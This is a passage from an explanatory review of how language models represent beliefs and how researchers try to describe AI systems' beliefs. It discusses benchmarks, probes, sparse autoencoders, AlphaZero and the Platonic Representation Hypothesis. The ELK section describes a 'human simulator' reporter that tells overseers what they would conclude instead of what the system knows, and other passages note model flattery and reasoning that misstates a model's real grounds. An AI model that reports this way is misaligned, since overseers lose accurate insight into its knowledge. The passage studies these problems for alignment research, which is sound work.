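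Asking GPT-6 Sol to reason step by step raised its scores on the narrative versions only to 42% at the fourth order and 44% at the fifth. You et al. got higher scores with a method called HopTrace, in which the model reads the story once and lists each event, who saw it, and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then works out the answer from the list. With this method, GPT-6 Sol scored 76% at the fourth order and 90% at the fifth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 70% and 81%, compared with 23% and 14% with step-by-step reasoning. The models can therefore extract much of the necessary information from a story, but often make mistakes when they have to combine it.

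Models still make many mistakes when extracting beliefs from a text. *OmniToM* (2026) tested how well models list the facts and beliefs in a text, using a score out of 100 that penalises both omissions and false entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 for facts, 53 for first-order beliefs and 55 for second-order and higher beliefs. Its score dropped from facts to beliefs but did not drop further with deeper nesting.

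Steele and colleagues have preliminary evidence of how a model represents second-order beliefs. For "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue", it appears to use the same slot for the colour as for a first-order belief, but a different router. If this is right, the model reuses its one-level mechanism, whereas Rapaport's program put one agent's belief space inside another's. A model that needed a separate router for each depth might have trouble with depths that were rare in its training data, though this is speculation.

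Researchers also don't know whether the strongest models work this way. They can patch activations only in models whose internal numbers they can access, so the lookback, router and out-of-date signal were all found in open models, most of them released in 2024. The results for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 measure only how well they answer.

### From answering to acting

A model may answer questions about a belief correctly but ignore that belief when choosing an action. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested this with 200 short simulations run by GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in November 2024. In one scenario, a character asks another "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the listener should treat the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi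 and Lenci expect the listener to take the question literally, as asking whether the window can be opened despite the broken handle.

In two of the five versions of each scenario, the researchers stated the relevant second-order beliefs explicitly, in sentences such as "Mark knows that Kyle knows that the window is broken". The model often chose the wrong action, and did no better with this information than without it. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that models may rely on learned statistical patterns instead of reasoning about beliefs. This is a reasonable suspicion about GPT-4o-mini, but the study provides little evidence about current models. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, since a listener who knows that they both know about the handle might reasonably take the question as a joke.

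Stronger models have done better in games where they had to anticipate an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models between August and October 2025. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee against a program that accounted for what the employee expected it to do. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents that reasoned at different depths and outperformed people.

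Weaker models earned more in the inspection game when the prompt asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. But Gemini 2.0 Flash improved even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher score does not always mean a model has a more accurate view of its opponent.

### Whose concepts the models use

If the slot holds the same "blue" for Anna's belief as for the facts, the model represents her belief with a concept it also uses to describe the world, as the own-concepts claim predicts. But Anna's concept of blue is the same as the model's, so the shared concept is also the correct one to use, and the result doesn't show what a model would do if their concepts differed.

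The other studies don't test differences in concepts either. Alice is wrong about where the truck is, but she has the usual concept of a truck. An out-of-date Python list contains a different letter, but from the same alphabet. Lombardi and Lenci's characters come closer to differing in concepts because they may interpret the same sentence differently, but they still share the concept of a window.

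*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches simulated pedestrians and estimates, for each of 24 places, whether a pedestrian believes that the place is open. Unlike a language model, the system stores its estimates explicitly, so researchers can edit one and see how the predicted destination changes. But its designers chose the 24 places and the two options in advance, so it can't represent beliefs that don't fit them. If a pedestrian believed that a café was open only to members, the system could record the café only as open or closed. A language model has no such list and can at least repeat an unfamiliar word that a character uses.

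A test of whether a model can represent beliefs in concepts other than its own would need a character who classifies things differently from the model. Suppose Anna has a single colour concept that covers both blue and green, and someone repaints her blue cup green while she is out. A model that applied its own colour concepts to her would expect her to notice a change of colour when she came back, while a model that allowed for her concept would not expect this.

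Even the right answer would not show how the model represents Anna's concept. The model might build "blue or green" from two of its own concepts, much as Barnden's program built "boiling" from vapour and expulsion. It would then correctly predict that she sees no change, but it could also say that she is unsure which of the two colours the cup is. Anna is not unsure, because for her there is only one colour. Asking the model whether she is unsure of the colour would help to show whether it has built her concept in this way.

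## Describing an AI system's beliefs in human concepts

The example of Anna's cup is about whether a language model can represent a person's belief when the two have different concepts. When researchers try to find out what a model believes, the roles are reversed, and people have to represent the model's beliefs. Developers who misdescribe what a system believes or wants may also misjudge whether it is safe to use.

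### Listing what a system believes and wants

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because a system with "kill" and "humans" active may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

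Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second program examines a system's computations and lists its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move itself. The log could not be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. It would have to list only the attitudes that are active or most important.

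Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by using "belief" and "desire" in a broad sense. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

The project descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. He wanted Karl's beliefs expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but developers can know almost everything about the computations in an AI system.

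Chalmers adds that a system might have attitudes to propositions that neither language can express. A log would then need new notation, which might still capture those propositions imperfectly. So he accepts that our descriptions of a system's beliefs may be only approximate, but he treats this as a reason to extend the language we use to describe them.

### Why a probe returns the labeller's concepts

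A probe learns to predict labels that people have attached to examples, so it can only detect what those labels describe. Chalmers discusses probes for a network that plays the board game Othello, including one that detects whether there is a black tile on the square e4. When researchers changed the activations that the probe relied on, the network made moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it represents the tile. But the researchers found this representation because they had chosen to look for it. If the network also tracked an arrangement of tiles that no player has ever named, nobody would have labelled examples of it, and no probe would find it.

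More flexible probes reduce this problem without removing it. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes can output "Greg lives in Italy" although nobody trained a probe for that proposition. But they can only output propositions that link a name to a country.

Accurate probes can also mislead researchers. Suppose a network sorts product reviews by whether the customer will buy again, and 95% of the time this gives the same result as sorting them by whether they are positive. A probe trained on the labels "positive" and "negative" could be right 95% of the time, and researchers might conclude that the network has the concept of a positive review. They would then wrongly expect it to sort a happy customer's review of her wedding dress with the positive reviews, even though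 she will never need another. Their conclusion would be an imputation in Barnden's sense, because it attributes their own concept to the network.

In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single neural network unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) labelling the network's concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours.

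Sparse autoencoders can be trained without labels. They are small networks that re-describe a model's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that used up to 34 million units. Just under half seemed interpretable, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but naming them still requires human concepts. In this study, Claude did much of the interpreting. The names can also be wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge unit also responds to other bridges, and a unit that is active when the model flatters people need not represent the concept of flattery, because one can flatter without having that concept.

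### Translating between two models of the world

Developers could instead train a system to answer questions in plain English about its beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how this might fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, can read the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

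Suppose the predictor has no concept of a diamond and records only what material is at each point in the vault. The reporter can answer in two ways. A "direct translator" says yes if the predictor's record has crystalline carbon on the pedestal. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. The first three cases in the table are used for training, and the fourth comes later.

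| What happens | Predictor's record of the pedestal | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters. | Crystalline carbon | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond. | Air | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens. | Air | A diamond and the edge of a photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fits a perfect photograph. | Air | A diamond | No | Yes |

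Both reporters answer all three training questions correctly, so their scores give no reason to prefer either. They differ only in the fourth case, where people most need help. A person who saw the video would label that case "yes", so adding it to the training set would make things worse by favouring the human simulator. The simulator accurately represents the beliefs of the people asking rather than the AI system's.

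Christiano and colleagues call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". The part that concerns concepts is "ontology identification", which means finding out how the predictor's model of the world corresponds to ours. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, gives this mapping as the core difficulty. A direct translator is in effect a bridge rule, like the one that turned Bob's "radon" into Ann's "unsafe", except that training has to find it because no programmer understands both vocabularies.

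The translation in the table is a single rule, but it could be far more complicated if the predictor thought in terms of low-level physics and the question was how many people are in the room. This makes it unreliable to penalise complicated reporters, which would otherwise be a natural way to favour the translator over the human simulator. The translator needs only definitions of a few concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But as the predictor grows, those definitions may become more complicated than that model.

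Other remedies have similar gaps:

- **Penalise slow reporters.** The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, so it may be faster. This fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer cheaply. Christiano and colleagues thought this remedy had more promise than the others they had considered up to that point.
- **Reward varied answers.** A simulator can only say what the video suggests, so its answers might vary less. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's state like a roll of the dice, to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers vary, but they don't report what the predictor knows.
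- **Teach people the predictor's model.** People who reasoned with the predictor's own concepts could label harder cases. But that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, and then they couldn't use it to answer the question.

Kuhn pointed out that historians can learn the concepts of phlogiston chemistry. But the last case shows that learning a believer's concepts helps only if the learner can also connect them to the concepts in the question.

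All these arguments are about the worst case. One researcher proposes a training method, and another describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. The arguments show that no method on the list is guaranteed to work, but not that real systems become human simulators. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

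Their goal is also narrower than Chalmers's. People can reject a plan based on just a truthful "no" about the diamond, even if they never understand how the theft would have worked. They don't need to represent most of the predictor's beliefs if they want only that answer.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Questions in human terms won't uncover a concept that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched in four steps:

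1. Before moving, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The team looked for a direction in its activations that was stronger throughout the continuation it chose than in worse ones, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept.
2. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the chosen continuation from a worse one. These served as examples of the concept.
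3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples, and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of those remaining.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

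| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn advance weakens Black's king enough for White to come out ahead with a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of them afterwards.

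The study had four players and no comparison group, so the result is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. A group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped rule this out. The third step also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the scores don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

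It is also unclear how new the concepts are. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it applies such ideas and how it combines them, for example because it gives less weight to losing pieces. Even so, the study counts against the idea that people can describe such a system only with the concepts they started with. The grandmasters began to predict moves they had been unable to find, without a translation of the concepts into words.

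### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues found the concepts they studied hard to describe, since any description in existing words makes a concept sound like one people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words instead. They concede that a long enough English description might capture any machine concept, but argue that such descriptions are too clumsy to reuse and combine. For example, English speakers would probably not have formed "houseboat" or "courthouse" if they had to explain what a house was each time.

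Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents that word. The rest of the model stays the same. The training examples pair a request containing the new word with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. They tried three words on Gemma, a small model from Google:

- **Length.** Gemma never met the test's length limits, such as 600 to 1,000 words, when the prompt said "ensure". It met them much more often when a new word replaced "ensure".
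- **Variety.** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It kept guessing 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses was only about 20%. Random guessing has a 69% chance within ten. A new word for varied responses greatly improved Gemma's chances.
- **Quality.** The researchers trained a word on the difference between the responses that Gemma itself scored highest and lowest. Asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma produced ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones.

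The first two words convey human concepts to Gemma. Only the third is meant to convey one of Gemma's concepts to people, and the researchers didn't test whether people who used it came to understand what Gemma counts as good.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a later Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked it to explain them. They put the model's explanation into a prompt in place of the word to see whether it had the same effect. The new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in Gemma's responses. Full descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and the first synonym that Gemma offered produced 25%.

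Gemma suggested a surprising synonym, "lack", for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from 43 sentences to 16 on average. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym", since people don't use it to mean brevity. But the short replies may just reflect a sensible guess at what an odd English phrase means.

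Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they learn from us, much as Burge's patient shares his doctor's concept of arthritis. If so, people could often take a model's descriptions of itself at face value, but "Lack" is a reason to test them first. The same caution applies when models write out their reasoning. Chalmers notes that researchers have found such reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer.

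### Whether capable systems come to share concepts

We would have less need for new words and translation if AI systems came to share our concepts as they improved. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

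To test this, researchers give two models the same items, such as 1,000 pictures. One measure, neighbour overlap, takes one picture, finds the ten others that each model represents as most similar to it, and counts how many are on both lists. Other measures, such as CKA, compare the whole pattern of similarities.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", across different designs and kinds of data and even between models and the human brain, but finds no agreement on what the models are converging towards. McGrath and colleagues (2022) provide another kind of evidence in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, although it was trained without human games.

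The most direct challenge is Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger or because researchers combine results from many layers. They shuffled the data to estimate the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. The trend towards greater similarity then largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of the whole pattern, but remained for neighbour overlap. As models get larger, they increasingly place the same items close together, but the distances between those items don't become more similar.

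In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction could itself have removed the trend, because it was applied to the highest score across layers. They conclude that it is still an open question whether the whole pattern converges. Agreement on close neighbours is therefore the better-supported finding.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in how they process their input, before they settle on an answer. They were also more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. CKA similarity was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from how people build the models rather than from what the models learn about the world. However, Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable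 without correction.

A different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level, fits this pattern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that probes for human concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85% accurate in the model's early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". But the deeper layers may simply discard information that the model no longer needs to choose its move, and a probe for human concepts can't reveal what replaces those concepts.

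*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations may also differ in content. Suppose one model has the concept of a squirrel, and another has Stich's concept of a "furrel", which also covers mechanical squirrels. If no test picture shows a mechanical squirrel, the two models could have identical lists of neighbours.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever brings models closer to it should also make them more like brains. Even then, people may not share a single set of concepts, since Marti and colleagues found at least five versions of every animal concept they studied.

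Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once systems surpass us, because we can't yet do what those systems will do. But greater ability alone doesn't necessarily widen the gap. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. A chess program that wins only by examining more positions per second doesn't need any concept that a grandmaster lacks.
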